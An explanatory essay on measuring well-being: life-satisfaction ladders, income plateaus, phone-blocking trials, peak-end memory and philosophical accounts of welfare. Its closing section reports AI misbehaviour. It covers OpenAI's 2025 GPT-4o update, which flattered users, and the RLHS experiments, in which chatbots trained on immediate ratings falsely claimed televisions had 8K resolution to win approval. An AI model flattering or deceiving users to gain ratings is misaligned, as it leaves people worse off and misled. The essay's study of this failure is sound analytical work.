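College graduates placed themselves about 0.3 steps higher than similar people without degrees, but had hardly any more positive feeling and reported more stress. Weekends improved positive feeling slightly more than a high income did, but people interviewed on a weekend placed themselves less than a hundredth of a step higher than people interviewed on a weekday.

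The weekend result is good evidence that an ordinary run of pleasant hours doesn't change people's ladder ratings. It also suggests that people don't simply report their current mood when asked about their lives. If they did, Saturday's ratings should have been noticeably higher than Tuesday's.

People who had a headache the day before rated their lives about half a step lower, but that one headache probably didn't cause the difference. They are more likely to have headaches often, and frequent pain is a good reason to rate one's life lower. Kahneman and Deaton add that headaches and time alone may look especially important for feelings because the survey measured all three for the same day.

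### The $75,000 plateau

Kahneman and Deaton's best-known result is that people with higher household incomes had more positive feelings and less sadness, worry and stress, but only up to about $75,000 a year. Ratings on the ladder kept rising with income above that level. People in the $90,000–120,000 band placed themselves 0.23 steps above those in the $60,000–90,000 band, and people with more than $120,000 were another 0.23 steps higher.

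Equal percentage increases in income are associated with about the same rise on the ladder. An increase from $30,000 to $60,000 goes with about the same rise as one from $60,000 to $120,000, although the second increase is twice as large in dollars. Researchers describe this as a linear relationship between life evaluation and the logarithm of income.

Killingsworth (2021), in *Experienced well-being rises with income, even above $75,000 per year*, found that feelings also rise linearly with log income. Phones prompted 33,391 employed American adults at random moments to answer "How do you feel right now?" on a continuous scale from "Very bad" to "Very good", which produced 1,725,994 reports. Average feeling rose about as steeply with log income above $80,000 as below it (slopes of 0.110 and 0.109).

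Killingsworth suggests that the yes-or-no questions in the earlier survey caused the plateau. A person who already answers "yes" to enjoyment can't report enjoying themselves more, and over 80 percent of the answers about positive feelings from people with higher incomes were already the highest possible. On his continuous scale, only 5.5 percent of answers were at the maximum. His participants weren't a representative sample, but their incomes were distributed much like those in the American census.

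Killingsworth and Kahneman then reanalysed the phone data together, with the psychologist Barbara Mellers as facilitator and co-author. *Income and emotional well-being* (2023) looked separately at happier and less happy people in each income band. The table gives the slope of happiness against log income at several points in the happiness distribution.

| Position in the happiness distribution | Slope up to $100,000 | Slope above $100,000 |
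|---|---|---|
| 5th percentile (least happy) | 2.34 | 0.25 |
| 15th percentile | 1.90 | 0.34 |
| 25th percentile | 1.52 | 1.12 |
| 35th percentile | 1.26 | 1.21 |

Happiness plateaued only among the least happy 15 to 20 percent. In the middle of the distribution, it rose with income at about the same rate throughout, and near the top it rose faster above $100,000. The researchers concluded that the 2010 questions had really measured unhappiness, because the answers distinguished miserable people from the rest but not contented people from delighted ones. They suggested that money may stop helping the unhappy minority because it doesn't relieve miseries such as bereavement and clinical depression.

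The joint paper therefore withdraws the claim that average happiness stops rising at $75,000. Deaton took no part in it and hasn't endorsed its conclusions. The paper does not revise the ladder result, which Killingsworth's data support, since life satisfaction also rose steadily with log income. Income correlated more strongly with life satisfaction (0.17) than with momentary feeling (0.09), but both correlations are weak. Median happiness differed by about five points out of 100 between household incomes of $15,000 and $250,000.

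The surviving plateau is also in dispute. Arslan (2024), in *The miseries that remain may yet be alleviated*, objects that Killingsworth and colleagues took the $100,000 threshold from the 2010 study instead of estimating it from the phone data, and that they fitted separate lines below and above the threshold without requiring them to meet. Among the unhappiest 15 percent, fitted happiness therefore jumps at $100,000, which is hard to explain if money is supposed to stop helping there.

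Crude questions may also partly explain why earlier comparisons of countries found only a weak link between wealth and feelings. *Economic development and emotional well-being* covers 33 European countries and measures each emotion with several graded questions. It finds that emotional well-being, much like life satisfaction, is correlated with economic development both across countries and within a country over time. The study doesn't claim that economic growth caused emotional well-being to improve.

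Kahneman and Deaton warn that their results compare people with different incomes and can't predict how anyone would react to a raise, whose pleasure probably fades as the person adapts. *Income Trajectories and Subjective Well-Being* suggests that feelings may follow recent changes in income while life satisfaction follows the long-term trend, partly because questions about feelings specify a period, unlike most questions about life satisfaction. If so, a steadily rising salary could keep improving someone's life evaluation even after it stopped bringing pleasure from month to month.

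### Blocking the internet on people's phones

Experiments provide better evidence of cause and effect. In *Blocking mobile internet on smartphones improves sustained attention* (Castelo, Kushlev and colleagues, 2025), 467 people agreed to install an app that blocked all internet access on their phones for two weeks. They could still call, text and use the internet on other devices. A randomly chosen half started immediately. The rest carried on as normal for two weeks as a comparison group, then started their own two-week block.

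Most participants found it hard to keep to the block. Only 266 set up the app, and 119 kept it active for at least ten of the fourteen days. Even so, average screen time in the group that started first fell from 314 minutes a day to 161. The main results include everyone who completed all three surveys, whether or not they kept to the block.

Castelo and colleagues combined life satisfaction, positive feelings and negative feelings into one index of well-being. The index improved by 0.46 standard deviations of individual change in the first group and 0.36 in the second. The comparison group did not improve while it waited. The researchers also texted participants four times a week to ask how they felt at that moment, on a scale from 1 to 10. During the first two weeks, mood averaged 6.62 in the group with the block and 6.02 in the comparison group, a standardized difference of 0.33.

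Castelo and colleagues report that life satisfaction and positive feelings both improved. It's harder to say which improved more, because the index combines them. Its effect size also isn't directly comparable with the one for the text messages, since one compares people with their earlier selves and the other compares two groups.

Under the firework rule, people used to a certain amount of stimulation from their phones should feel bad when it is cut, then less bad as their reference level falls. Mood did rise during the block, by about 0.05 points per message, but it was also higher on average than the comparison group's, which the rule doesn't predict. The most likely reason is that people found other things to do. They spent more time socializing in person, exercising and being outdoors. They also slept slightly more and felt more in control of themselves. Some may have expected to feel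 better, since they had volunteered and knew they were blocking the internet.

*Does putting down your smartphone make you happier?* describes a German trial in which some participants gave up their smartphones for a week, some used them for an hour less each day that week, and the rest carried on as usual. Both changes improved life satisfaction, and the improvement was stronger and more stable four months later among people who had only cut down. The researchers didn't measure positive emotions, so the trial can't show whether participants also felt better day to day.

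Hunt Allcott and colleagues, in *The Welfare Effects of Social Media* (2020), paid Facebook users to deactivate their accounts for the four weeks before the 2018 American midterm elections. When surveyed at the end, these users reported slightly more happiness and life satisfaction than those who had kept their accounts. Their answers to daily text messages also suggested that they felt better, but the difference was small enough that it could have been due to chance. People may have judged their lives a little better without feeling measurably better from day to day, or the text messages may have been too imprecise to detect a small effect.

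Each of these trials makes a single cut in stimulation and holds it for one to four weeks. They show that life satisfaction can respond to a change in daily habits within weeks, but a gain from using a phone less doesn't imply an equal loss from using it more. None of the trials tests escalating stimulation, so they provide little evidence about a feed that becomes slightly more exciting every week.

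### Judging a stranger's whole life

Some experiments have asked people to judge a complete life, including its ending. In *End Effects of Rated Life Quality*, Diener, Wirtz and Oishi (2001) had participants rate descriptions of invented lives. Participants rated a wonderful life that ended abruptly higher than the same life with some mildly pleasant years added at the end. Diener, Wirtz and Oishi named this the James Dean effect, after the film star who died in a car crash at 24. In the version Mah and Bernstein describe, the added five years were pleasant but less happy than the rest.

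The reverse happened with terrible lives. Participants preferred one with extra, moderately bad years at the end to one without them. Diener and colleagues called this the Alexander Solzhenitsyn effect, after the Russian novelist who survived the Soviet labour camps.

Both results resemble the cold-water experiment, in which most men chose the trial with an extra half-minute of milder pain. The participants who judged the lives largely ignored their length, as people do with film clips. Invented numbers can illustrate what different scoring methods would predict for a life with thirty years at +9 and five more at +6.

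| Life | Total | Average per year | Peak-end score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thirty years at +9 | 270 | 9 | 9 |
| Five years at +6 added at the end | 300 | 8.6 | 7.5 |
| Five years at +6 added in the middle | 300 | 8.6 | 9 |

Someone who rated a life by averaging its years would lower the rating by the same amount wherever the extra, milder years came. Diener and colleagues tested this and found that ratings fell less when those years came in the middle, which suggests that the ending has some additional influence. This doesn't show that the last minute of a colonoscopy has the same influence, because the end of a life can change what the rest of it seems to have been for.

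People's ratings of how happy a life was can even depend on events after the person's death. *Posthumous events affect rated quality and happiness of lives* describes a study in which American college students read eighteen short life stories, some with a reversal of fortune after the person died. These reversals affected the students' ratings of how happy the life had been, as well as how good it was. Since the person couldn't have felt these events, at least some of the ratings must reflect how the story turned out and not only how the life felt to the person living it.

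People answering the ladder question rate where they stand now, without knowing how their lives will end, and they draw on years of memories. Readers judging a life story know how it ends and have only a paragraph to go on. They also lose nothing by preferring the shorter story, though they would probably accept five mildly pleasant extra years for themselves.

People can also misjudge how satisfied others are with their lives. In *Does Living in California Make People Happy?*, Schkade and Kahneman asked students in the Midwest and Southern California to rate either their own life satisfaction or that of a similar student in one of the two regions. Students in the two regions were about equally satisfied, but those rating someone else expected the Californians to be more satisfied. They were thinking about obvious differences, such as the weather, which matter less to people who live with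 them every day. Schkade and Kahneman call this error a *focusing illusion*.

### When the answer changes but the life doesn't

Similarly, an earlier survey question may direct people's attention and change how they judge their own lives. Angus Deaton's *The Financial Crisis and the Well-Being of Americans* (2012), which used the same Gallup survey, found that people placed themselves lower on the ladder when interviewers had just asked them political questions. The drop was larger than the one the survey recorded during the worst of the financial crisis. People who had just been thinking about the state of the country may have carried some of their dissatisfaction over to their own lives.

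A survey can limit this problem by always asking about life first. Killingsworth did so for two other measures of life satisfaction, a single question with four answers and a five-question scale. Participants completed both before answering anything about their income, and on a separate occasion from the phone prompts. Both measures rose linearly with log income, as answers to his main question did, so the order of the questions can't explain that result.

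People can also change how they use the scale. Suppose the carpenter's life improves from 70 to 84 and then to 98, while his idea of the best life he could have rises from 100 to 120 and then to 140. He answers 7 each time, and his answers are identical to those of someone whose life and standards never changed. The crowd's ratings also stayed at 4 as the organizers fired more and more rockets, but the extra rockets gave the crowd no extra pleasure per minute, whereas the carpenter may be enjoying his life more and judging it by a higher standard.

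People can't be raising the top of the ladder in exact proportion to what they have, because rich and poor would then give the same answers on average, and the income results show that they don't. A partial shift is still possible, and it would make the effect of income on people's lives look smaller than it is.

Kahneman was once much more critical of these questions. According to the psychology blog Replication Index, he argued in 1999 that judgements of life satisfaction were unreliable and biased, and that positive and negative feelings were better indicators. The psychologist Ed Diener thought life satisfaction and both kinds of feeling were important. Long-running surveys have mostly relied on life satisfaction. The German Socio-Economic Panel, for example, has asked about it since 1984 but added questions about feelings only in 2007.

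The case for keeping both measures is that they respond to different things. Ladder scores barely change at weekends, so they are a poor way to find out whether people enjoyed their weekend. They are more useful for finding out whether people with a degree or a higher income rate their lives more highly. Averaging thousands of answers removes much of the random variation between people, but not a bias that shifts everyone's answers in the same direction, such as one caused by a badly placed political question.

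Asking people how their satisfaction has changed introduces another error. Long-running surveys in Britain, Germany and France have recorded people's satisfaction at the time and later asked them to recall it. People who were satisfied when asked to look back tended to remember more improvement than their earlier answers showed, and dissatisfied people tended to exaggerate how much things had got worse. A company that asked its happiest customers whether their lives had improved since they signed up would therefore get flattering answers even if nothing had changed. Asking the same people before and after avoids this error, but the two answers won't be on the same scale if their standards have risen in the meantime.

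## Which score, if any, should count as the person's good?

Even if measured perfectly, the three scores could rank the same experiences differently. Someone choosing between a longer pleasure and a better memory therefore needs a view about *well-being* or *welfare*, the terms philosophers use for what is good for a person. Each score has defenders, and some philosophers think that no score based on people's feelings or judgments is enough.

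### The axioms for adding up moments

The most exact case for total felt pleasure is in *Back to Bentham?*, where Kahneman and colleagues ask how anyone should rank curves of momentary liking from worse to better. They propose three rules, or axioms:

1. Adding a neutral stretch, neither pleasant nor unpleasant, leaves the total unchanged.
2. Raising liking at any moment never lowers the total.
3. Replacing one part of an experience with a part that has a higher total raises the total of the whole.

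The argument depends mostly on the rule about replacing parts. This rule means that someone can judge each part without knowing what came before or after it, a property called *separability*.

Kahneman and colleagues prove that, given some technical conditions, the axioms hold exactly when experiences rank in order of

∫ v(L(t)) dt

where v is a function that converts momentary liking, L(t), into value. The value of a neutral moment is zero, and v never falls as liking rises.

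The proof divides an experience into equal intervals. Because of separability, each interval can have its own score, and the value of the experience is the sum of those scores. By the first axiom, ten pleasant minutes have the same value whether ten neutral minutes come before them, after them or not at all. The same feeling must therefore have the same score whenever it occurs. As the intervals shrink toward zero, the sum becomes an integral.

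The conversion function v allows for a scale whose points are unequally spaced. If one minute at −5 is as bad as two minutes at −3, for example, then v(−5) is twice v(−3). If a further axiom holds, that giving two experiences the same boost in liking for the same length of time never changes which is better, the conversion is unnecessary and the score is total felt pleasure.

So the order of experiences doesn't matter, only the time spent at each level of liking. The total can never fall from adding a pleasant stretch or rise from adding a painful one.

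Peak-end scores and plain averages both violate the first axiom. A painful episode that peaks and ends at 8 has a peak-end score of 8, but adding one neutral minute at the end lowers it to 4. Adding ten neutral minutes to ten minutes at +6 lowers the average from 6 to 3. Anyone who accepts the axioms can still use these formulas to predict what people will remember, but not to measure how good the experience was.

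Kahneman and colleagues apply the axioms only where someone has already decided, through "a separate value judgment", that pleasure is the relevant criterion, so the axioms don't show that pleasure is what matters. They think it is the relevant criterion for some human outcomes but not all. A patient choosing between two sedatives can probably make that judgment, but a couple deciding whether to have a child probably can't.

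### Does the order matter?

Mitrouchev (2023), in *From Decision Utility to Experienced Utility*, suggests that the order of experiences may matter. In his example, John rates a football game at 6 and the beer he drinks afterwards at 7, for a total of 13. If he drinks the beer first, he rates it at 5 and the game at −3, for a total of 2.

Kahneman and colleagues had already answered this kind of objection. Their axioms are about feelings, which change when the order of events changes. They agree, for example, that the pleasure of a strenuous walk depends on whether a person spent the morning playing tennis or working at a computer. John's two afternoons contain different readings, and their sum correctly shows that the beer is better after the football. A real counterexample would need one afternoon to be better than the other even though both had the same readings in a different order, such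 as 6 then 7 and 7 then 6.

Mitrouchev suggests limiting separability to episodes that are far enough apart not to affect each other. This precaution is sensible if a planner gives each event a fixed number of points, but unnecessary if the planner measures feelings as they happen.

Mitrouchev also questions *time neutrality*, the rule that every moment has equal weight. Kahneman and colleagues defend the rule partly because discounting the future favours acts with immediate benefits and long-term harms, including many self-destructive habits. Mitrouchev imagines a man whose feelings score −2 when he gets up for work and 7 when he plays with his cat in the evening, and who gives the evening more weight.

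The philosopher Derek Parfit, whose argument Mitrouchev discusses, would ask for the man's reason. Parfit imagined someone who doesn't care about pain on future Tuesdays and would choose agony on a Tuesday over much milder pain the next day. Parfit calls this irrational, because the day of the week is no reason to prefer more pain. The cat owner does have a reason. He values his cat more than his job, so he is giving extra weight to the activity rather than the hour. His case is stronger evidence that he cares about things besides pleasure than that some hours count for more.

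In *Back to Kahneman*, Read (2024) raises the more practical question of when anyone could safely make the separate value judgement. He proposes two conditions. *Comprehensiveness* means the measure captures everything relevant that a person feels at each moment. A colonoscopy patient's pain ratings may fail this condition, because the patient might also feel fear, hope or curiosity. *Personal independence* means an episode would add the same amount to any life it became part of. Read can't think of an episode that meets this second condition, and provisionally concludes that people can rarely make the judgement with confidence about anything shorter than a whole life.

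This seems too strict for many decisions. A dentist comparing two injections can reasonably assume that her choice will make no difference by next week. But it is a serious problem for escalating stimulation, which raises the reference level and so changes how later experiences feel.

### Uphill and downhill lives

*Well-Being and Time* (Velleman, 1991) gives a better counterexample than John's afternoons. One life begins with deprivation and a troubled youth and ends with success and a peaceful retirement. Another begins with a blissful childhood and ends in misery. Suppose every moment in one life matches an equally good or bad moment in the other. Velleman thinks most people would still consider the improving life better. *The Significance of a Life's Shape* (Dorsey, 2015) calls this idea the "shape of a life hypothesis."

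Velleman thinks that what matters is the meaning an event gets from its place in the person's life story, and that later years don't count more just because they are later. If a politician knew only that he would have ten years of success, in either his thirties or his fifties, he would probably be indifferent. He would care if he knew that the later decade would follow a long climb and the earlier one would come before a collapse.

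Velleman illustrates this by comparing two lives. In one, ten unhappy years of marriage end in divorce, followed by a happy second marriage. In the other, the unhappy years lead to happiness with the same spouse. Both lives could feel equally good from day to day, but Velleman prefers the second because the bad years contributed to the later happiness.

He also objects that if well-being added up over time, a person's childhood would limit how well or badly their life could turn out. It would, but not by much. If each year is scored from −10 to +10, an 80-year life that starts with fifteen years at +5 can total anywhere from −575 to +725. After fifteen years at −5, the range is −725 to +575. Most outcomes are still possible after either childhood, so this consequence is less strange than it sounds.

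*Hedonists* hold that pleasure is the only thing good for a person and pain the only thing bad. One of their replies, described in Daily Philosophy's *Happy Endings*, is that people misjudge the comparison because they pay too much attention to the second half of each life, when the improving life is better. Trout's *Happy Endings and Illusions of Narrative Coherence* discusses Velleman's work alongside the peak-end rule and the James Dean effect. If a milder ending can make people misjudge half a minute of cold water, a happy ending might make them misjudge a life. This reply weakens the comparison of uphill and downhill lives, but it weakens the marriage example less, because both of those lives end happily.

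Another reply keeps the sum but changes what counts as a good moment. *A new well-being atomism* defends the view that a life's value depends only on the value of each of its moments, but its account of momentary well-being is meant to include relationships between moments. A happy evening in the fifteenth year of a marriage might then be worth more because of the difficult years before it. Kahneman and colleagues dealt with the effects of order in much the same way, by including them in the momentary reading. But people may not feel this extra value, and if they don't, they can't record it with a sliding knob.

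### Haydn and the oyster

If pleasure can be added up, enough very mild pleasure can outweigh almost anything. BLTC Research reproduces an example from the philosopher Roger Crisp's *Mill on Utilitarianism* (1997), in which an angel is handing out lives. Someone asks for the life of the composer Joseph Haydn, who will die at seventy-seven. The angel offers an oyster's life instead, which can last as long as the person likes but will contain only mild pleasure, like that of a very drunk human floating in a warm bath.

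Suppose Haydn's life averages +6 per year for seventy-seven years, a total of 462. An oyster averaging +0.1 per year would match that total after 4,620 years and exceed it if it lived any longer.

The proof in *Back to Bentham?* assumes a maximum duration, so it doesn't cover an oyster with unlimited time. But the maximum can be any length, and 10,000 years would be enough for the oyster to get the higher score. The axioms also allow the function v to give very mild pleasures a value of zero, which would avoid this result. The oyster's life would then be worth nothing however long it lasted, but a person's mildly pleasant hour in the bath would also be worth nothing.

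John Stuart Mill held that some pleasures are so superior in quality that no quantity of a lesser pleasure can match them. This would make Haydn's life better than the oyster's, but it means no longer measuring a life's value by the integral of momentary pleasure over time, unless the lesser pleasures are worth nothing. The blog post *Utilitarianism Wins Outright Part 32* instead accepts that the oyster's life is better by orders of magnitude.

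Some pleasures get worse when they last too long. Crisp's *Hedonism Reconsidered* (2003) gives the example of a whiff of perfume that would become nauseating if it lingered. Adding up momentary pleasure can account for this, because the person enjoys the smell less as it lingers. The oyster is a harder case because its pleasure never fades.

People tend to neglect duration, which is a reason to be cautious about their preference for Haydn's life over the oyster's. But they know how long the oyster will live, and people who compare a long and a short episode side by side usually do take duration into account. So their choice is some evidence that they value something besides the amount of pleasure in a life, though it doesn't prove they are right to.

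### The case for the remembered rating

A bad memory of a colonoscopy can keep a patient from returning for another, so a doctor has reason to care about that memory even if only health and pleasure matter in the end. Mitrouchev goes further, imagining a patient who has had both a short procedure and a longer, more painful one, but remembers the longer one as less unpleasant. He suggests that if the patient needs a third procedure, it may be right to choose the longer kind, because the patient's own memory is what matters to him.

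But the patient's preference depends on a mistake about how much pain he felt. He might change his mind if the doctor showed him his minute-by-minute ratings, and it would be odd if the longer procedure were better for him only as long as he hadn't seen them.

Mitrouchev also doubts that people's choices and their well-being differ as much as Kahneman thought. He cites a study of British households by Akay and colleagues that found striking similarities, on average, between what people chose and what would maximize their reported well-being. If that is generally true, economists could go back to judging outcomes by people's choices. But an average is weak evidence about the cases where memory misleads people, and those are the cases where the choice of score matters.

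Kahneman and Sugden (2005) offer a better argument in *Experienced utility as a standard of policy evaluation*. They suggest that one could see life as an accumulating stock of good and bad memories. Because memory is "more like a photograph album than a home movie", the life with the most pleasure might not produce the best stock of memories. Mitrouchev adds that this could explain why people buy souvenirs and take holiday photographs.

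This argument is about the pleasure of remembering, which isn't the same as a remembered rating. Read distinguishes memory as a measure of past pleasure from memory as a source of new pleasure. The new pleasure is felt at particular moments, so it already counts toward total felt pleasure.

Counting how unpleasant an experience is to remember could even justify the longer cold-water trial. For the men who felt the water getting warmer, the extra half-minute added about 3.2 point-minutes of discomfort, where one point-minute is a minute at a reading of 1. If the milder memory made thinking about the trial 0.1 points less unpleasant, they would need to think about it for about 32 minutes to offset the extra discomfort.

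### Anticipation, event and recall

Baucells and Bellezza show how to include these pleasures in the total. In their model, momentary liking for a pleasant event, whether before, during or after it, is

(c − r) × f

where c is the intensity of the event, r is the reference level and f is a fraction that shrinks with distance in time from the event. During the event, f is 1. The reference level rises from the start of anticipation and freezes when the event ends.

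The table applies a simple version of the model to a trip with an intensity of 8. The numbers are invented. The reference level closes the gap at a continuous rate of 10 percent a day, and f shrinks at 20 percent a day in both directions.

| Notice | Length of trip | Anticipation | Trip | Recall | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2 days | 0 | 14.5 | 32.7 | 47.3 |
| 2 days | 2 days | 11.9 | 11.9 | 26.8 | 50.6 |
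| 10 days | 2 days | 18.6 | 5.3 | 12.0 | 36.0 |
| None | 4 days | 0 | 26.4 | 26.8 | 53.2 |

(Some rows don't add up exactly because of rounding.)

Two days' notice improves the trip because the traveller can look forward to it. With ten days' notice, she is so used to the idea by the time she leaves that she loses more pleasure during and after the trip than she gains beforehand. A longer surprise trip gives her more pleasure while it lasts but less afterwards, because she has adapted further by the time it ends. If memories faded by only 5 percent a day, the four-day surprise trip would be worse overall than the two-day one, totalling 134 against 145.

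Baucells and Bellezza asked people whether kissing their favourite film star would be more memorable if it happened once or once a day for a week. Sixty-eight percent chose once. They were predicting their memories of an imaginary event, so this shows only that people find it plausible that a single experience would be more memorable than a repeated one.

We can therefore use the model to answer the photograph-album argument without a remembered rating. If someone would rate a trip at 9 out of 10 but never thinks about it, the memory adds nothing to the total. The remembered rating still helps predict what people will choose, but these arguments give little reason to treat it as the person's good.

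The model covers only one event at a time, so it leaves out what else a person might have enjoyed while reminiscing. It also assumes the event has a constant intensity, so it can't show how people would anticipate or remember an escalating schedule.

### The case for life evaluation

People may also care about what they have done with their lives, whether or not it is pleasant to remember. Kahneman came to think that most people care about this more than about momentary pleasure. In a 2018 interview that Mitrouchev quotes, he said people wanted to be satisfied with their lives, which depends on "the story they tell about their lives". *Happiness fast and slow* (2024) describes this as a change of mind in favour of life satisfaction.

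In the same interview, however, he said he still thought momentary happiness mattered, but that most people weren't interested in it. This is a claim about what people want, and we would need a further argument to draw a conclusion about what is good for them.

One argument for using life evaluation is that people should be able to set their own priorities. Read gives the example of Vincent van Gogh, who, at least according to legend, struggled all his life without reward. His moments may have been worse than those of someone with a happy but unremarkable life, but a life evaluation would let him take his paintings into account, and he might still have preferred his own life.

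In *Hedonism Reconsidered*, Crisp doubts that being satisfied with one's life could be good in itself, unless the satisfaction is a pleasant feeling. Total felt pleasure already includes any such feeling, and a mere judgement seems to be an opinion about how good the life is rather than part of what makes it good. Van Gogh could reply that his opinion is still worth having, because he knows what he was trying to achieve, which a record of his moods doesn't show.

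Another objection to life evaluation is that people can become content by lowering their expectations. Suppose a weaver in a village without a school or a clinic places herself on step 7 of the ladder. Then she visits a cousin in the city and starts to imagine a better life. She now places herself on step 5, although nothing in her life has got worse. If the ladder measured her good, the visit would have harmed her by showing her what she was missing.

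Momentary liking has a similar problem, because someone who adapts to hardship may stop feeling bad about it. One could count only the evaluations of people who know what other lives are possible, but ordinary surveys don't measure whether respondents know this.

Mitrouchev suggests looking at the *capability approach* of Amartya Sen and Martha Nussbaum, which judges a life by what the person is able to do and be. Nussbaum's list of ten central capabilities includes bodily health, play and affiliation with other people. By this standard, the weaver is badly off without a clinic, however she feels about it. But someone else has to decide what goes on the list, and the weaver may disagree. Mitrouchev thinks people are more likely to agree on such a list than on rankings of pleasure and pain.

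Robert Nozick's *experience machine* tests all three scores. Mitrouchev describes it as a machine that would give a person maximum pleasure while they floated in a tank. Nozick thought we would have good reasons to refuse, because we want to do things and be a certain kind of person, and because the machine would cut us off from any deeper reality. If the machine also provided wonderful memories and a firm belief that life was going well, a person inside it would have the highest possible score on every measure. Anyone who would still refuse must think that something else matters too.

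*QALYs versus Experience* (OHE, 2008) summarizes a lecture in which Kahneman concluded that no single measure of utility was sufficient for valuing health. The same seems true of well-being in general. Of the three scores, total felt pleasure over a long enough period best measures how good an experience felt. Life evaluations can include achievements and relationships that this total leaves out, but they also depend on what people have learned to expect.

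### An escalating schedule that stays enjoyable

Suppose a man makes a curry every Friday for a year, adding a little more chilli each week, and enjoys each one at +4. Adding up the moments gives a total of 208. Suppose also that if he had kept the chilli at the same mild level, he would have enjoyed each curry at only +1, because he was already used to that much. By this method, adding more chilli each week is clearly better, and the rising amount doesn't count against it.

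Counting his other meals could change the total. If the hot curries make each of his other six dinners one point less enjoyable, he gains 4 points on Friday and loses 6 over the rest of the week, for a net of −2, compared with +1 for the mild curry. He could truthfully say that he enjoyed every curry and still have less pleasure overall.

He might also want the next curry more than he will enjoy it. Crisp defines pleasure as an experience a person desires because of how it feels at the time, so a craving for more chilli isn't enough to make eating a curry a pleasure.

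A peak-end score is +4 for the year, the same as for a single month, so it provides no reason to keep going once he has a good memory. It also gives a bad ending far too much weight. If the last curry makes him ill and he rates it at −8, the total falls only from 208 to 196, but the peak-end score falls from +4 to −8.

His life evaluation probably won't change unless the curries come to mean something to him. In Velleman's view too, adding more chilli wouldn't make his life an improving one, because his enjoyment has stayed the same. Even if it had grown, a rising trend alone doesn't give earlier events a new meaning. The answer might be different if he had finally mastered his late mother's recipe after ruining dozens of dinners.

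On the capability approach, what matters is how the habit affects the rest of his life. If it damages his health, or his friends stop coming to dinner because they can't eat the food, he has lost something important even if he enjoys every mouthful.

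## What has happened when AI systems were aimed at immediate approval?

A chatbot's developers, rather than its users, decide how warm or flattering it is, often guided mainly by what users thought of each answer at the time. A common training method is *reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF), in which people compare or rate a program's answers and training adjusts the program to produce more of the kind they rated highly.

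People can approve of an answer without enjoying it. Suppose a woman describes a mole to a chatbot, which tells her to see a doctor this week. She feels worse, but she rates the answer as very helpful and gives it a thumbs-up. She then doesn't open the app again for a month. The answer scores well on helpfulness and approval but badly on mood and engagement. Most of the evidence on AI and immediate ratings is about approval, although one large British trial also recorded people's moods.

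### An update that users liked

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released a new version of its GPT-4o model in ChatGPT. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the new version flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. AI researchers call such excessive agreeableness *sycophancy*. By Sunday 27 April, staff could see something was wrong. They changed the model's standing instructions that night, and on Monday they began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

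OpenAI trains its models with several *reward signals*, which score each answer for qualities such as correctness, safety and whether users like it. Training makes high-scoring answers more likely. The April update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks.

Adding a signal can change which answer scores highest, even if the other signals stay the same. Suppose someone asks whether to quit their job tomorrow, and the model can give a candid answer or a flattering one. In this invented example, the candid answer scores 8 on the main signal and 4 on thumbs ratings, and the flattering one scores 5 and 9. The candid answer wins by 7.6 to 5.4 if thumbs ratings make up a tenth of the total, but the flattering one wins by 7 to 6 if they make up half. The winner changes once thumbs ratings make up more than three eighths of the total.

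OpenAI's early assessment was that adding a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, like several other changes, had looked beneficial on its own, but that together the changes weakened the main signal that had been holding sycophancy in check. OpenAI does not describe an experiment that removed only the ratings signal, so its account doesn't establish how much of the sycophancy came from users' ratings.

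The checks before release also relied on approval. OpenAI gave the update to a small number of users in an A/B test, which compares two versions by measures such as thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage. Some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but none of the formal tests measured sycophancy, and OpenAI released the update because the users seemed to like it. If the model had learned to win thumbs-up ratings by flattering people, a test that counted those ratings would have made it look better.

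User feedback also had some use, since it was among the signals staff monitored over the weekend when they discovered the problem. In an earlier statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI admitted focusing too much on short-term feedback and said it planned to give heavy weight to long-term satisfaction. Neither measure would necessarily show whether people had enjoyed their conversations or were better off for them.

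### Rating the advice before the television arrives

In *RLHS*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) tested the effects of immediate ratings in a setting where they could calculate how well each shopper had done. They trained small chatbots to advise shoppers who needed a particular feature, such as 8K resolution in a television. The chatbot had a table of the features and prices of three products. The shopper couldn't see the features and had to ask the chatbot about them.

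No people took part in the training. Another language model played the shopper, decided what to buy and judged which of two chatbot services was better. For each kind of advice, Liang and colleagues collected 10,000 of these comparisons to train the chatbot. They scored the shopper's outcome as follows:

- Buying nothing scores 0.
- Buying something without the required feature scores −1.
- Buying something suitable scores the lowest price of any suitable product divided by the price paid. If two suitable televisions cost $400 and $500, the cheaper one scores 1 and the dearer one 0.8.

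When the simulated shopper gave its rating right after the conversation, satisfaction rose steadily during training while the shopper's outcomes got worse. In the main experiment, the average outcome fell below zero, so shoppers would have done better to buy nothing. In one example, the trained chatbot described two televisions as having 8K resolution when neither did.

A simplified calculation shows how immediate ratings can reward a false answer. Suppose none of the three televisions has 8K resolution. If the chatbot's answer is honest, the shopper buys nothing and scores 0. If its answer is that one of them does, she buys it and rates the service by how well she expects to do. Let p be her confidence that the answer is true, and suppose that the television would score 1 if it were. Her expected outcome is

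p × 1 + (1 − p) × (−1) = 2p − 1

At 90 percent confidence, she expects an outcome of 0.8, so she rates the false answer above the honest one, even though her real outcome is −1. Training on her rating therefore rewards the chatbot for raising her confidence, whether or not the television is good.

Liang and colleagues instead simulate what happens next and collect the rating afterwards. The shopper buys the television, learns whether it has 8K resolution and only then judges the advice. Her earlier confidence no longer affects the rating, so the false answer scores −1 and the honest one 0. They argue that misleading her then can't raise the chatbot's score, provided its claims can't influence the simulated outcome. In their experiments, training on these later ratings improved both satisfaction and outcomes. They found the same contrast with chatbots that recommended restaurants and online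 courses.

Two of the shopping chatbots were then tested on 200 people. Each person received a shopping requirement, asked one of the chatbots about the products and decided whether to buy. Participants rated their satisfaction from 1 to 5 immediately, and again after the buyers had learned whether their purchase met the requirement. Buyers could then keep or return the product, and the regret rate was based on the returns.

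| | Trained on immediate ratings | Trained on ratings after simulated outcomes |
|---|---|---|
| Immediate satisfaction | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Satisfaction after learning the outcome | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Outcome score | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

The honest chatbot's immediate ratings were only 0.05 lower, which could easily be chance with about 100 people per chatbot. A shop that collected ratings only at the checkout would have no reason to prefer the honest chatbot, although customers who used it did much better. People in this experiment couldn't tell whether they were getting pleasant falsehoods or unpleasant facts, so they weren't choosing the falsehoods over the facts.

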